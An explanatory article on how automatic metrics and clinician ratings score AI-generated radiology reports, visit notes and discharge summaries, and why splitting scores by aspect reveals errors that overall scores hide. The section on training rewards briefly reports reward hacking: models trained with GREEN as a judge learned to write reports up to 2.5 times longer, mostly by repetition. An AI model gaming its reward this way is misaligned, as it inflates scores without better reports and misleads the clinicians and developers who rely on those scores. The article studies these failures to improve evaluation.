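# Scoring generated medical text aspect by aspect to find where evaluation metrics fail

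## How generated medical text is scored

Generated medical text is text about a patient written by a computer program, such as a radiology report from an X-ray image, a clinic note from the recording of a visit, or a summary of a long hospital record. It is usually a draft that a clinician checks, corrects and signs. Developers mostly judge these drafts with metrics, which are automatic procedures that take the program's text (the candidate) and return a score or a count of errors. Most metrics compare the candidate with a reference, which is the text an expert wrote about the same patient. Some instead compare it with the source, which is the transcript or record the program worked from. This is often the only option for visit notes and summaries, because nobody has written a reference. Radiology has the most developed set of metrics, and nearly all of them started with chest X-rays.

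Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues (2024), in *MAIRA-2*, describe a Microsoft model that drafts chest X-ray reports. They say a draft must be at least as good as what the radiologist would have written, with nothing invented or left out, and easy for the radiologist to verify.

Mistakes in generated medical text can harm patients, though to very different degrees. An invented finding can send a patient for a procedure they don't need, and a missing one can leave a disease untreated. *ReEvalMed* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a report that describes an 8 cm tumour as 4 cm, which can lead to entirely different treatment. It treats as harmless a report that places a breathing tube within 0.9 cm of the carina (the fork of the windpipe) when the reference says within 1 cm. Each report has one wrong number in one sentence, so counting wrong words would score the two mistakes the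 same. Much of the history of these metrics has been a search for something better to count than words.

### Word overlap

The oldest metric still in common use comes from machine translation. In 2002 Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, proposed a cheap stand-in for human judges of translations. BLEU works on n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4 it computes a precision $p_n$, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A reference word can only match as many times as it occurs there, so a candidate that repeats "the" seven times, against a reference with two, gets 2/7. Precision alone would reward very short candidates, so BLEU multiplies the geometric mean of the four precisions by a brevity penalty:

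$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot (p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & c > r \\ e^{1-r/c} & c \le r \end{cases}$$

Here $c$ and $r$ are the lengths of the candidate and the reference. ROUGE-L, a 2004 metric for summaries, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. It then compares that sequence's length with the length of each text.

Suppose the reference is "no pleural effusion is seen" (a pleural effusion is fluid around the lung) and the candidate is "pleural effusion is seen", which reports the effusion that the reference rules out. All four of the candidate's words occur in the reference, so word precision is 4/4. Four of the reference's five words occur in the candidate, so recall is 4/5. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 2 × 1 × 0.8 / 1.8, or 0.89. ROUGE-L is also 0.89 because the four shared words are in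 the same order. BLEU is 0.78, and it is below 1 only because of the brevity penalty, since every n-gram in the candidate has a match.

The candidate "there is no pleural fluid" is correct, but it shares only three of its five words with the reference, so its word F1 is 0.60. Its ROUGE-L is 0.40, and its BLEU is 0 because it shares no three-word run with the reference. All of these metrics score it lower than the incorrect sentence.

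Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU to rank translation systems. They acknowledge in a footnote that it only has to match human judgment on average over a whole test corpus, and that scores for single sentences will often differ from human judgment. If the same accidents of wording affect every system, they roughly cancel when the systems are compared. They don't cancel for a clinician, who reads one report about one patient. Papineni and colleagues also warn against comparing scores across different set-ups, since the same human translator scored 0.35 against four references and 0.26 against two.

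### Embedding similarity

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, went after the paraphrase problem. Their example is the reference "people like foreign cars", for which BLEU prefers "people like visiting places abroad" to "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore replaces exact matching with embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a language model represents each word in its context. The procedure compares every word in the candidate with every word in the reference by cosine similarity (1 if two embeddings point the same way) and pairs each word with its closest counterpart. With $x_i$ for the reference's embeddings and $\hat{x}_j$ for the candidate's, scaled to length 1:

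$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i} \max_{j}\, x_i^{\top}\hat{x}_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{|\hat{x}|}\sum_{j} \max_{i}\, x_i^{\top}\hat{x}_j, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Raw scores tend to fall in a narrow range, so many users rescale them to make a pair of unrelated sentences score near 0.

"Fluid" and "effusion" should now count as similar, which helps the correct paraphrase. The effect on the reversed sentence is less clear. Four of the reference's five words still have an obvious match in the candidate, and "no" is only one of the five terms in the average. The embedding of "effusion" shifts somewhat when "no" comes before it, so the score should drop, but the size of the drop depends on the language model and can't be worked out from the formula alone.

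### Labels, entities and composites

Another approach is to extract clinical facts from both texts and compare them. *CheXbert* (Smit, Jain and colleagues, 2020) introduced a trained labeler that fills in 14 fields from a chest X-ray report: twelve abnormalities, one for support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, and one for "No Finding". Each field is labeled blank, positive, negative or uncertain, except that "No Finding" can only be blank or positive. To score a candidate, researchers run the labeler on it and on the reference, then compute F1, treating the reference's labels as correct. In the effusion example, the label changes from negative to positive, so the reversed sentence now counts as an error.

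The 14 fields leave out details such as side and size, so a collapsed left lung gets the same label as a collapsed right lung, and a small effusion gets the same label as a large one. The labeler also makes mistakes. Smit and colleagues measured an average F1 of 0.798 against a radiologist's annotations, close to the 0.805 of a second radiologist. The labeler's F1 was 0.928 for pneumothorax (air that has escaped around the lung) but only 0.664 for lung lesions.

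*RadGraph* (Jain, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) introduced a scheme with much wider coverage. Radiologists annotated 500 reports, and a model trained on their annotations turns any report into a graph. Each node is an entity, either anatomy or an observation marked as definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent. Each edge is one of three types of relation: an observation is located at some anatomy, one word modifies another, or one observation suggests another. The review *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* describes how RadGraph F1, the metric based on this scheme, compares the graphs of the generated and reference reports. The metric matches nodes that agree in text and type, and edges that agree in both ends and type, then averages the F1 for nodes and the F1 for edges.

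Applying those steps by hand to the effusion sentences gives the reversed candidate and the correct paraphrase the same score. The reference has two nodes, "pleural" (anatomy) and "effusion" (definitely absent), with one edge between them. In the reversed candidate, "effusion" is definitely present, so one of the two nodes matches and the edge doesn't. Node F1 is 0.5, edge F1 is 0, and RadGraph F1 is 0.25, a big improvement on 0.89. But in the correct paraphrase, the second node is "fluid", which doesn't match "effusion", so the score is again 0.25. The graph records the negation, but the metric doesn't account for different words that name the same thing.

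Each metric fails in its own way, so combining several, as RadCliQ does, might reduce failures. *RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software package of radiology metrics, describes RadCliQ as a linear model that combines BLEU, BERTScore, a CheXbert similarity and RadGraph F1, fitted to the number of errors radiologists had counted. Its output represents errors, so lower is better, although some leaderboards print the reciprocal so that higher is better in every column. A bad RadCliQ score doesn't show the developer which finding was wrong.

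### Language-model judges

Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, made that complaint about RadCliQ and built a metric that lists the errors. They had GPT-4 compare 100,000 pairs of reports, then trained a smaller open model on its answers, so that a hospital can score its own reports without sending patient data to an outside company. The model reads the reference and the candidate, names the findings they share, and sorts the errors into six types:

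- a finding that the reference doesn't contain
- a missing finding
- a wrong location
- a wrong severity
- a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference doesn't make
- a missing comparison with an earlier scan

It also divides errors into clinically significant ones, which could change a decision about the patient, and insignificant ones. The score is

$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings} + \text{significant errors}}$$

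and 0 if nothing matches. A candidate with six matched findings and two significant errors gets 6/8, or 0.75, however many insignificant errors it also contains. The reversed effusion sentence gets 0. All of this depends on the model reading correctly and on its idea of what is significant.

RadFact, which Bannur and colleagues introduced together with MAIRA-2, scores reports by entailment rather than by a list of error types. A text entails a sentence if the sentence must be true whenever the text is. A language model decides whether the reference entails each sentence of the candidate. The share of sentences that pass is called logical precision, and it falls when the candidate contains fabrications. Logical recall is the share of reference sentences that the candidate entails, so it falls when the candidate leaves something out. MAIRA-2 matched or beat every earlier model on BLEU and several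 clinical metrics when tested on MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays and reports. Its logical precision there was 52.9%, meaning that the reference did not entail nearly half of the sentences the model wrote.

RadFact can mark a true sentence as unsupported. For example, if a candidate correctly mentions an old fracture that the radiologist didn't write down, the reference doesn't entail it. The other reference-based metrics share this weakness. Checking the candidate against the source instead of the reference avoids the problem, and the same entailment questions work for visit notes with little change. However, recall against the source is harder to define, because a good note leaves out most of what people said during the visit.

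### Which metrics researchers still report

Researchers mostly report the newer metrics alongside the older ones. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026), published in November, reports BLEU-4, ROUGE-L and METEOR (another overlap metric from translation) alongside CheXbert F1, RadGraph F1 and GREEN. In May, *CCS* (2026) reported BLEU-4, ROUGE-L, BERTScore, CheXbert F1 and RadGraph F1, among others. The public leaderboard ReXrank uses BLEU-2, BERTScore, a CheXbert similarity and the reciprocal of RadCliQ, according to *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026), which follows the leaderboard's set-up and adds a language-model judge. Even newer metrics include CRIMSON, which weights each error by its clinical context, and RadMatch, which pairs up individual findings.

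Two papers that report the same metric may have computed it differently. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* notes that some studies use all 14 CheXbert labels and others only five, and that some average over conditions, which gives a rare disease as much weight as a common one, while others pool all the labels. Xu and colleagues found that studies used BERTScore with different underlying models, with and without rescaling, and used several versions of RadGraph F1 with different rules for a match. In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026), twelve pairs had no positive label on either side, so the researchers had to choose an F1 for them and used 1. A labeler that works at one hospital may also not work at another. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical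 practice* found that CheXbert's performance varied on the study's own data, so the researchers built a second labeler and reported results from both.

Metrics are also used to train models. The November report generator learned partly from a reward that averages three RadGraph scores. This part of the training doesn't discourage errors that don't lower the reward, and Li and colleagues worry that a poor metric could push models toward unsafe text.

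### Testing the metric itself

Scoring a text is separate from checking whether the scores can be trusted, which requires testing the metric itself.

Researchers test a metric in two ways. One is to have experts judge a set of candidate texts and check whether the metric agrees with them. Ostmeier and colleagues used ReXVal, a dataset in which six radiologists counted the errors in 200 candidate reports. The other is to insert a known error into correct text and check whether the score changes. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used both methods to test a new judge, and its controlled test mixed 8,723 sentences containing an inserted error with 10,790 unchanged ones. With inserted errors, the right answer is known in advance, but the errors may not resemble those that real systems make, which is the main reason to keep using expert judgments.

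Agreement with experts usually comes as Kendall's tau, which measures how far two rankings of the same items agree. Take four reports in which radiologists found 0, 1, 3 and 5 errors, and call them A, B, C and D. A metric scores them 0.80, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.30. Four reports make six pairs. In five of them the report with fewer errors has the higher score, so those pairs are concordant. The pair A and B is discordant, since B has the extra error and the better score. Tau is the difference between the two counts over the number of pairs:

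$$\tau = \frac{\text{concordant} - \text{discordant}}{\text{all pairs}} = \frac{5 - 1}{6} \approx 0.67$$

Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. Error counts often tie, so most papers use tau-b, a variant that corrects for ties. If a high score means a good report, an ideal metric has a tau of −1 with the number of errors. Xu and colleagues report GREEN's agreement with radiologists on significant errors as −0.183. Huang and colleagues flip the sign so that higher is better, and report 0.193 on the same 624 pairs of reports.

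Without ties, a tau of 0.63 means that a metric orders about four pairs in five the way the experts do. A tau of 0.18 means about six in ten, compared with five in ten by chance. Ostmeier and colleagues measured a tau of 0.63 for GREEN against the total number of errors in ReXVal, where the radiologists' agreement with one another ranged from 0.48 to 0.64. Huang and colleagues measured 0.180 for GREEN against the total on the 624 pairs. A metric's tau on one set of reports may therefore not carry over to another.

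Tau also gives every discordant pair the same weight. If the metric had ranked A and B correctly but reversed C and D, tau would still be 0.67, even if D's two extra errors were a missed pneumothorax and a tumour reported at half its true size.

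## What a single overall score hides

Many overall scores give every error the same weight. Suppose two systems draft reports for the same patients. System A leaves out 2 findings and invents 6, while system B leaves out 5 and invents 3. Each makes 8 errors, so a metric that counts errors gives them the same score.

Now let each omission count triple. A gets 2 × 3 + 6 = 12 and B gets 5 × 3 + 3 = 18, so A is better. If each fabrication counts triple instead, A gets 2 + 6 × 3 = 20 and B gets 5 + 3 × 3 = 14, so B is better. The reports are the same in both cases. With a weight $w_o$ for an omission and $w_f$ for a fabrication, the difference between the two totals is

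$$(2w_o + 6w_f) - (5w_o + 3w_f) = 3(w_f - w_o)$$

A therefore ranks higher if omissions are weighted more heavily than fabrications, and B ranks higher if the reverse is true. Counting all errors equally is also a choice of weights, and in this example it produces a tie. The ranking is the same under all weights only if one system is at least as good as the other on every aspect. For example, if A had made 2 omissions and 2 fabrications, it would beat B under any positive weights.

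A metric's weights aren't always obvious from its formula. GREEN's formula, for example, penalizes omissions more than invented findings, although it appears to treat all significant errors alike. If a reference has eight findings, a candidate with all eight and three invented ones scores 8/(8 + 3), or 0.73. A candidate that leaves out three and invents nothing scores 5/(5 + 3), or 0.63, because each omission adds an error and also removes a match. Many clinicians might agree with that weighting.

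Readers also can't tell from the score which kind of error a candidate made. A candidate that matches all five findings in a shorter reference and invents three also gets 5/8, so 0.63 could mean three omissions or three fabrications. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) notes that a single score may also penalize clinically significant and insignificant errors equally.

### Equal scores from clinicians

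Doctors' overall ratings lose information too. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini et al., 2026) compared 292 summaries written by a GPT-4o tool with physicians' summaries of the same hospital stays. Two clinicians from a pool of eight rated each summary from 1 to 5 for completeness, correctness and conciseness, without knowing its source. The researchers then added up the three ratings.

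The AI's and the physicians' summaries had the same median total score, 14.0. But the AI summaries had a lower median for completeness (4.5 against 5.0) and a higher one for conciseness (5.0 against 4.5), with no significant difference in correctness. A simple sum lets a point gained for conciseness offset a point lost for completeness, which a doctor taking over the patient's care might not accept. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries but only 85.3% of the AI's.

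Missing content may not explain all of that gap, since reviewers may have recognized the AI's style. Most ratings were also near the top of the scale, which makes small differences hard to detect. Still, by scoring completeness separately, Mehri and colleagues found 20 AI summaries rated 2 or lower. Half of these lacked part of the clinical course, and 45% lacked part of the management plan. A developer can act on these omissions but could not have identified them from the two total scores, which were both 14.0.

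*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) reports a similar pattern, although its reviewers gave an overall rating directly instead of adding up parts. Across 100 hospital stays, the AI and physician summaries averaged 3.67 and 3.77 out of 5 for overall quality, which was not a significant difference. The AI summaries were more concise and coherent but less comprehensive, and they averaged 2.91 errors each, against 1.82 for the physicians'. Reviewers rated the potential for harm as low for both, but higher for the AI summaries (0.84 against 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 7). Two sets of summaries can therefore get similar overall ratings even when one has over 50% more errors. The analysis dates from July 2024, so these error counts are weak evidence about current models.

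### Scores that barely respond to the error

The clinicians in those two studies noticed differences that cancelled out in the overall score. An automatic metric may barely reflect such differences at all. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026), which describes Harrison.ai's model for drafting X-ray reports, compares several metrics on individual outputs and records whether a radiologist would accept each output.

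| Study | Output | Acceptable? | BERTScore | CheXbert similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neck | "Cervical spondylosis." | Yes | 0.819 | 0.609 |
| Shoulder | "Cannot be determined from this image." | No | 0.819 | 0.307 |
| Chest | Report of consolidation and effusions | Yes | 0.855 | 0.624 |
| Same chest | Report that denies any effusion | No | 0.843 | 0.461 |
| Pelvis | Report of the bone lesion | Yes | 0.899 | 0.843 |
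| Same pelvis | "Pelvic asymmetry" | No | 0.812 | 0.653 |
| Another neck | Detailed report, some spinal levels differ | Yes | 0.871 | 0.661 |

The short correct diagnosis and the non-answer have the same BERTScore to three decimal places. They belong to different patients, but an average over a test set would also combine scores from different patients. On the chest X-ray, the BERTScores of an acceptable report and one that denies an effusion the patient has differ by only 0.012. CheXbert similarity does better on the non-answer, but it scores "Pelvic asymmetry" higher than the acceptable chest report. BLEU, ROUGE-L and RadGraph F1 are 0 for both the correct neck diagnosis and the non-answer.

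Mall and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, and every output from their own system in the table is acceptable, so the table can't show how often such failures happen. Splitting a score into parts also doesn't fix a metric that can't detect the error. To find which errors the metric misses, someone has to judge each aspect independently and compare those judgments with the metric's scores.

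Mall and colleagues' replacement metric compares findings and gives no credit when a candidate contradicts the reference. Its verdicts matched the radiologist's on six of the seven outputs. It rejected the last report in the table, apparently because the spinal levels were labeled differently. Mall and colleagues acknowledge that the metric "remains a single aggregate". They are now developing a framework called C6, with six separate scores: coverage of findings, correctness, level of detail, safety, clarity and fit with the institution's style.

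### Metrics with a narrower job

The general argument comes from research on translation and summarization. In *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) survey about twenty years of criticism of how researchers evaluate generated text, and they call the idea of a single reliable score a myth. In one dataset they discuss, people's ratings of the summaries' language quality had almost no correlation with their ratings of how much of the source the summaries covered. They also cite a study that altered texts in 34 ways, such as changing numbers or jumbling the word order, and concluded that a metric tuned for overall quality measures no individual aspect correctly.

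Most metric developers try to raise their metric's correlation with human ratings of quality. Gehrmann and colleagues question that goal because they consider quality too poorly defined to be worth correlating with. They would prefer metrics that measure less but work on a wider range of texts. A narrow metric is also easier to prove wrong. If a metric is supposed to detect reversed negation, it fails when changing "no effusion" to "effusion" leaves its score unchanged. Failure is much harder to define for a metric of quality.

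Their evidence doesn't come from medical text, and they assume that failures found in one kind of text probably carry over to others. Separate scores also need clear definitions, since replacing one vague score with six would be little improvement. A review they cite found 204 named dimensions of quality in 165 papers, which reduced to 71 distinct criteria, and researchers had used "fluency" for 15 different things.

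### The case for keeping one number

A hospital that scores drafting systems on six aspects still has to pick one to buy. If each system is better at something, the hospital must weigh the aspects against each other, whether or not it writes the weights down. *Composite indicators of country performance*, an OECD paper on indices that rank countries, says that composites are valuable because they put a lot of information into an easily understood form, but warns that they can be misleading and easy to manipulate.

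Gehrmann and colleagues distinguish selecting the best model from finding out how good it is, which largely settles the dispute. A hospital can select a model by a single score, using weights set before it sees the results, and keep the separate scores alongside to see how good the model is. C6 is meant to work this way, with a weighted sum whose weights each site can change. An emergency department might emphasize coverage and safety, while a cancer clinic following tumours over time might put more weight on correctness and detail. The hospital can also check how much the weights would have to change for another system to come first, and in the example of A and B, any change is enough.

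Training seems to need a single number even more than buying does. In GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a prompt, and training favours those with above-average rewards. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when developers add up several rewards before making that comparison. With two answers and two yes-or-no rewards, if one answer earns neither reward and the other earns one, the totals are 0 and 1. GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which gives −0.71 and 0.71. If the second answer earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2, but the results are still −0.71 and 0.71, so the answer gets no more credit for meeting both goals than for meeting one.

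Liu and colleagues instead normalize each reward separately and then add the results, which gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case. This method trained better than GRPO in their tests on tool use, mathematics and programming. *BalCapRL* (2026), which is about image captions, proves that summing rewards before normalizing them makes combinations with the same weighted sum indistinguishable. The objection is right that training still ends up with one number per answer, but building that number from separately normalized scores can keep more of their information.

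Choosing weights may not be enough in training either. Liu and colleagues found that if one goal is much easier than another, the model often improves on the easy one whatever the weights. They therefore give the easier reward only once the harder one passes a threshold. For example, a developer of report generators might reward brevity only in drafts with few omissions. Some such protection seems necessary because a single score can be gamed. In *RadMatch*, Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) point to a case where GREEN, used as a judge in training, rewarded reports up to 2.5 times longer, mostly through repetition.

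The statistical objection, that testing more aspects raises the chance of a false difference, is harder to answer. If a researcher compares two equally good systems on six independent aspects, using the usual 5% threshold for significance, the chance of at least one false difference is $1 - 0.95^6$, or 26%. With twelve aspects it is 46%. If the aspect scores tend to rise and fall together, the risk is lower but usually still above 5%.

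Drug trials with several outcomes also face the problem of multiple tests, which *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, addresses. Researchers can combine the outcomes into one and run a single test. The FDA says this removes the problem, but that researchers should still carefully examine the effects on the components. They can also require success on every critical outcome, which lowers the chance of a false claim of benefit but raises the chance of missing a real one. A hospital could likewise require that a new system be no worse on either omissions or fabrications. Researchers can also name their main comparison in advance and treat results on the other aspects as hypotheses to test on new reports.

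These methods don't solve the problem of small samples. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a survey in which the median human evaluation covered only 100 texts, too few to detect small differences between models. If 2 reports out of 100 contain a certain error, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 0.2% to 7%. An aspect score from such a sample is nearly useless for ranking systems on rare and dangerous errors. Planting errors in reports provides enough examples to test a metric, but it can't show how often a system makes those errors.

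Detailed annotation is also expensive. In one project that Gehrmann and colleagues describe, marking the errors in a 300-word text took 20 to 30 minutes and cost about $30. At that rate, 100 texts would cost about $3,000 and take a single annotator 33 to 50 hours, and physicians would presumably charge more. But the annotators found kinds of errors that automatic metrics could not detect. Their annotations can also be reused to compute a new total with different weights, which isn't possible from old totals alone because they can't be split into omissions and fabrications. Rating each aspect from 1 to 5, as Mehri and colleagues did, is cheaper, but the ratings don't show which sentence is wrong.

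Finally, splitting the judgment may not bring it closer to that of experts. Corbière and colleagues found that a single call to a judge model agreed with radiologists about as well as their finding-by-finding method did. Splitting can even reduce accuracy. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026), four model judges decided whether a reference supported an answer fully, partly or not at all. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with several correct answers each, the judges were 7.25 to 15.5 percentage points less accurate when they checked the answer claim by claim than when they applied one general rubric.

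The partly supported answers in that test included only half of the correct items, and checking the claims an answer makes doesn't reveal what it leaves out. When three of the judges instead split the reference into pieces and looked for each one in the candidate, they beat the general rubric by 12.5 to 21.3 points. Zhang had built the labels to reward completeness, so the test was close to ideal for this method. On 60 answers that Zhang labeled by hand to a looser standard, checking the candidate's claims did slightly better than the rubric.

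A single judge call may be the better choice if the only goal is to rank systems, and it is often cheaper. A developer who wants to know what to fix still needs the separate scores and has to check each one against clinicians' judgments. Agreement between model judges cannot replace that check. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) describes a procedure that splits rubrics into narrow criteria and clarifies their wording. Afterwards, the judges agreed more often with one another but no more often with humans.

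## Choosing the aspects to score

An aspect list names the properties of a text that an evaluator scores separately. Some lists name types of error to count, such as a wrong location, and others name qualities to rate, such as thoroughness. If an error doesn't fit any item on the list, annotators either ignore it or record it under the wrong one, so the developer can't find it in the results.

### What makes a list usable

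An aspect deserves its own score if a mistake in it could change what the reader does next, so the choice depends on the reader. *DOCLENS* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposes metrics for visit notes and other medical texts, and leaves out fluency and coherence because they don't directly affect treatment outcomes. PDSQI-9, a form for rating summaries of patients' records, includes similar aspects. Its reader is a doctor about to see a patient whose earlier notes came from other clinicians, and a badly organized summary can make a fact easy to miss.

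Annotators also have to tell each aspect from the others. In ReEvalMed, Li and colleagues define "description" as a lesion's size, shape and edges, but they also have a separate aspect for size and distance, so a wrong diameter fits both. Two annotators could spot the same error and still report different totals. A rule that all measurements go under size would fix this.

If two people label the same sample independently, their disagreements will show which aspects need such rules. In *Objectify, Don't Delete*, Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026) had a second clinician relabel ten visit notes. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), was 0.61 for omitted facts but only 0.41 for unsupported statements. One annotator's count of unsupported statements therefore depends a good deal on who the annotator is.

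The list should also cover the errors that occur. An "other" category helps check this, because if many errors fall into it, the list is missing something. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* sorts errors into five categories, and its "other" category contains both wrong units and ambiguous punctuation. Writing centimetres instead of millimetres makes a lesion ten times too large, so a developer would want to count that error separately from a misplaced comma.

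Finally, the annotators need enough information to judge each aspect. *Impact of a Digital Scribe System on Clinical Documentation Time and Quality* dropped "up-to-date" and "synthesized" from an existing form because the students rating the notes had heard only a recording of the visit and couldn't answer those questions. A new setting may also require additional aspects. *Democratizing cost-effective, agentic artificial intelligence to multilingual medical summarization through knowledge distillation* added three for summaries in Arabic: syntax, precise use of medical language and cultural competence.

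### Type and severity

The type of an error and its severity are separate facts, and annotators should record both. This practice comes largely from translation. Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM, is a framework that a European research project developed in the early 2010s. An annotator marks the words that contain an error, picks a type from a hierarchy (accuracy, fluency, terminology and so on) and then picks a severity, such as minor or major. With $n_{t,s}$ for the number of errors of type $t$ and severity $s$, and $w_{t,s}$ for their weight, the total penalty is

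$$\text{penalty} = \sum_{t}\sum_{s} w_{t,s}\, n_{t,s}$$

In 2021, Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google used MQM to compare machine translation systems, giving 1 point for most minor errors and 5 for most major ones. A translation with four minor wording errors gets 4 points, while one with three minor wording errors and a major mistranslation gets 8.

ReXVal, the dataset from which GREEN takes its six error types, also separates an error's type from its clinical significance. According to *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset*, radiologists labeled clinically significant and insignificant errors under each of the six categories, so every report has twelve counts. One category, "incorrect severity of finding", is easy to confuse with the severity of the error itself. Calling a mildly enlarged heart severely enlarged is a significant error in this category, while calling a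 severely enlarged heart moderately to severely enlarged is an insignificant one.

Annotators also need a definition of "significant". Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, planted errors of 13 types in answers to health questions and asked 12 reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, whether each error would change the diagnosis or management. Two reviewers judged each of 117 pairs of answers and agreed on 69%. Most of the disagreement came from four types of error, including overconfidence and needless advice to seek urgent care. Without those types, agreement was 84%. An overconfident answer can mislead a patient without changing the recommended treatment, so a developer who cares about such errors needs a definition that covers more than management.

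### Lists for radiology reports

Some of ReXVal's six categories describe what went wrong (a finding or a comparison was added or omitted), while others describe what the error was about (location or severity). This makes some errors hard to classify. If the reference has "left rib fracture" and the candidate has only "rib fracture", an annotator could reasonably choose omission or location. If the reference reports that fluid in the lungs has improved and the candidate reports that it has worsened, the comparison is wrong, but ReXVal's comparison categories cover only added or omitted comparisons.

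Li and colleagues also point out that ReXVal doesn't adequately cover size, distance, uncertainty, internal contradictions or how a lesion looks. They built ReEvalMed's list from consultations with clinicians and from guidelines on lung nodules, lung cancer screening and heart scans. It has ten clinical aspects:

- location
- severity
- description
- negation
- the type of scan
- size and distance
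- comparison with earlier scans
- internal contradiction
- terminology
- uncertainty

Two further aspects, grammatical noise and style, mainly serve to check that a metric tolerates harmless differences.

Li and colleagues label each error with its aspect, its type (omission, fabrication or inaccuracy) and whether it is significant. The rib fracture without a side is therefore an omission about location, and the reversed comparison is an inaccuracy about comparison. This removes much of ReXVal's ambiguity, but some overlap remains. For example, changing "no evidence of pneumothorax" to "pneumothorax is present" both reverses a negation and adds a false finding.

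Using more aspects also leaves fewer errors in each. Ten aspects with three types and two levels of significance make 60 combinations, and most would be empty in a sample of 100 real reports. ReEvalMed's list is a good source of errors to plant. For annotating real reports, a shorter list is probably better, with related aspects merged unless a developer would fix their errors differently. *Radiology Report Generation Models Evaluation Dataset For Chest X-rays (RadEvalX)*, a dataset modelled on ReXVal, has eight categories.

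### Lists for notes and summaries

DocLens, the framework of Xie and colleagues, has only three aspects. It computes two of them, completeness and conciseness, from claims, which are statements of a single fact. A language model splits the reference $y$ into a set of claims $L_y$ and the candidate $y'$ into a set $L_{y'}$. An evaluator model then checks which claims the other text entails, much as RadFact does with sentences:

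$$\text{completeness} = \frac{|\{l \in L_y : y' \Rightarrow l\}|}{|L_y|}, \qquad \text{conciseness} = \frac{|\{l \in L_{y'} : y \Rightarrow l\}|}{|L_{y'}|}$$

The remaining aspect, attribution, applies when a generated note cites lines of the doctor's conversation with the patient. It has two scores, the share of sentences that their cited lines fully support and the share of citations that are needed. A citation is needed if the sentence's cited lines together support it, and the line in question either supports the sentence alone or would leave it unsupported if removed. For example, if a sentence cites lines 21, 22 and 23 but only the first two are relevant, the sentence is supported and two of its three citations are needed.

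The conciseness score doesn't distinguish fabricated claims from true but unimportant ones, because both lower it equally. Like other reference-based metrics, DocLens also depends on a complete and correct reference. Xie and colleagues tested it partly on ACI-Bench, a public collection of doctor–patient conversations with expert notes. Gupta and colleagues had clinicians check 40 of those reference notes. The clinicians found that all 40 inappropriately left out something discussed in the visit, and 32 contained at least one unsupported sentence.

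Doctors who have read the patient's notes use PDSQI-9 to judge whether a summary is accurate, thorough, useful, organized, comprehensible and succinct. They also judge whether it reflects enough understanding of the patient to support a plan of care, cites its sources properly and avoids stigmatizing language. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) describes how a panel of nine people, including physicians, software developers and data scientists, adapted the form from PDQI-9, which assesses notes written by physicians. In the first of three rounds, the panel reviewed the literature and looked for known weaknesses of language models. It removed "up-to-date" and "consistent", which it thought other aspects covered, and added citations and stigmatizing language. The panel then wrote definitions and scoring instructions, and three senior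 physicians tried the form until they agreed on the wording.

Seven physicians later made 779 evaluations of 200 summaries. The intraclass correlation, a measure of reliability that is 1 when raters are perfectly consistent, was 0.867 for the average of several raters. If each average came from four to seven people, the usual conversion gives about 0.5 to 0.6 for a single rater. The researchers had also told the models to write some bad summaries, and a wide range of quality tends to raise the correlation. A hospital with one reviewer per summary would probably get noisier scores.

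Each evaluation took about ten minutes, so Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) tried having language models fill in the form (*Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*).

### One error under several lists

Li and colleagues give the example of a significant error in which the candidate describes a lung mass as 8 cm when the reference describes it as 3 cm. Another list, in *RadCoT*, has a category for numerical errors, which include incorrect measurements and units.

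| List | Where the error goes | What the result leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ReXVal | No category for size; wrong severity is the closest | That a measurement was wrong |
| ReEvalMed | Size and distance, although description also fits | Little, if annotators agree on the aspect |
| DocLens | Lowers completeness and conciseness | The type of error and its significance |
| PDSQI-9 | Lowers the rating for accuracy | Which fact was wrong |
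| *RadCoT* | Numerical errors | Its significance, unless recorded separately |
| *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* | Inconsistency if the report contradicts itself, otherwise perhaps "other" | That a measurement was wrong |
| MQM | Mistranslation, if the reference is treated as the source text | Little, if the annotator marks the number |

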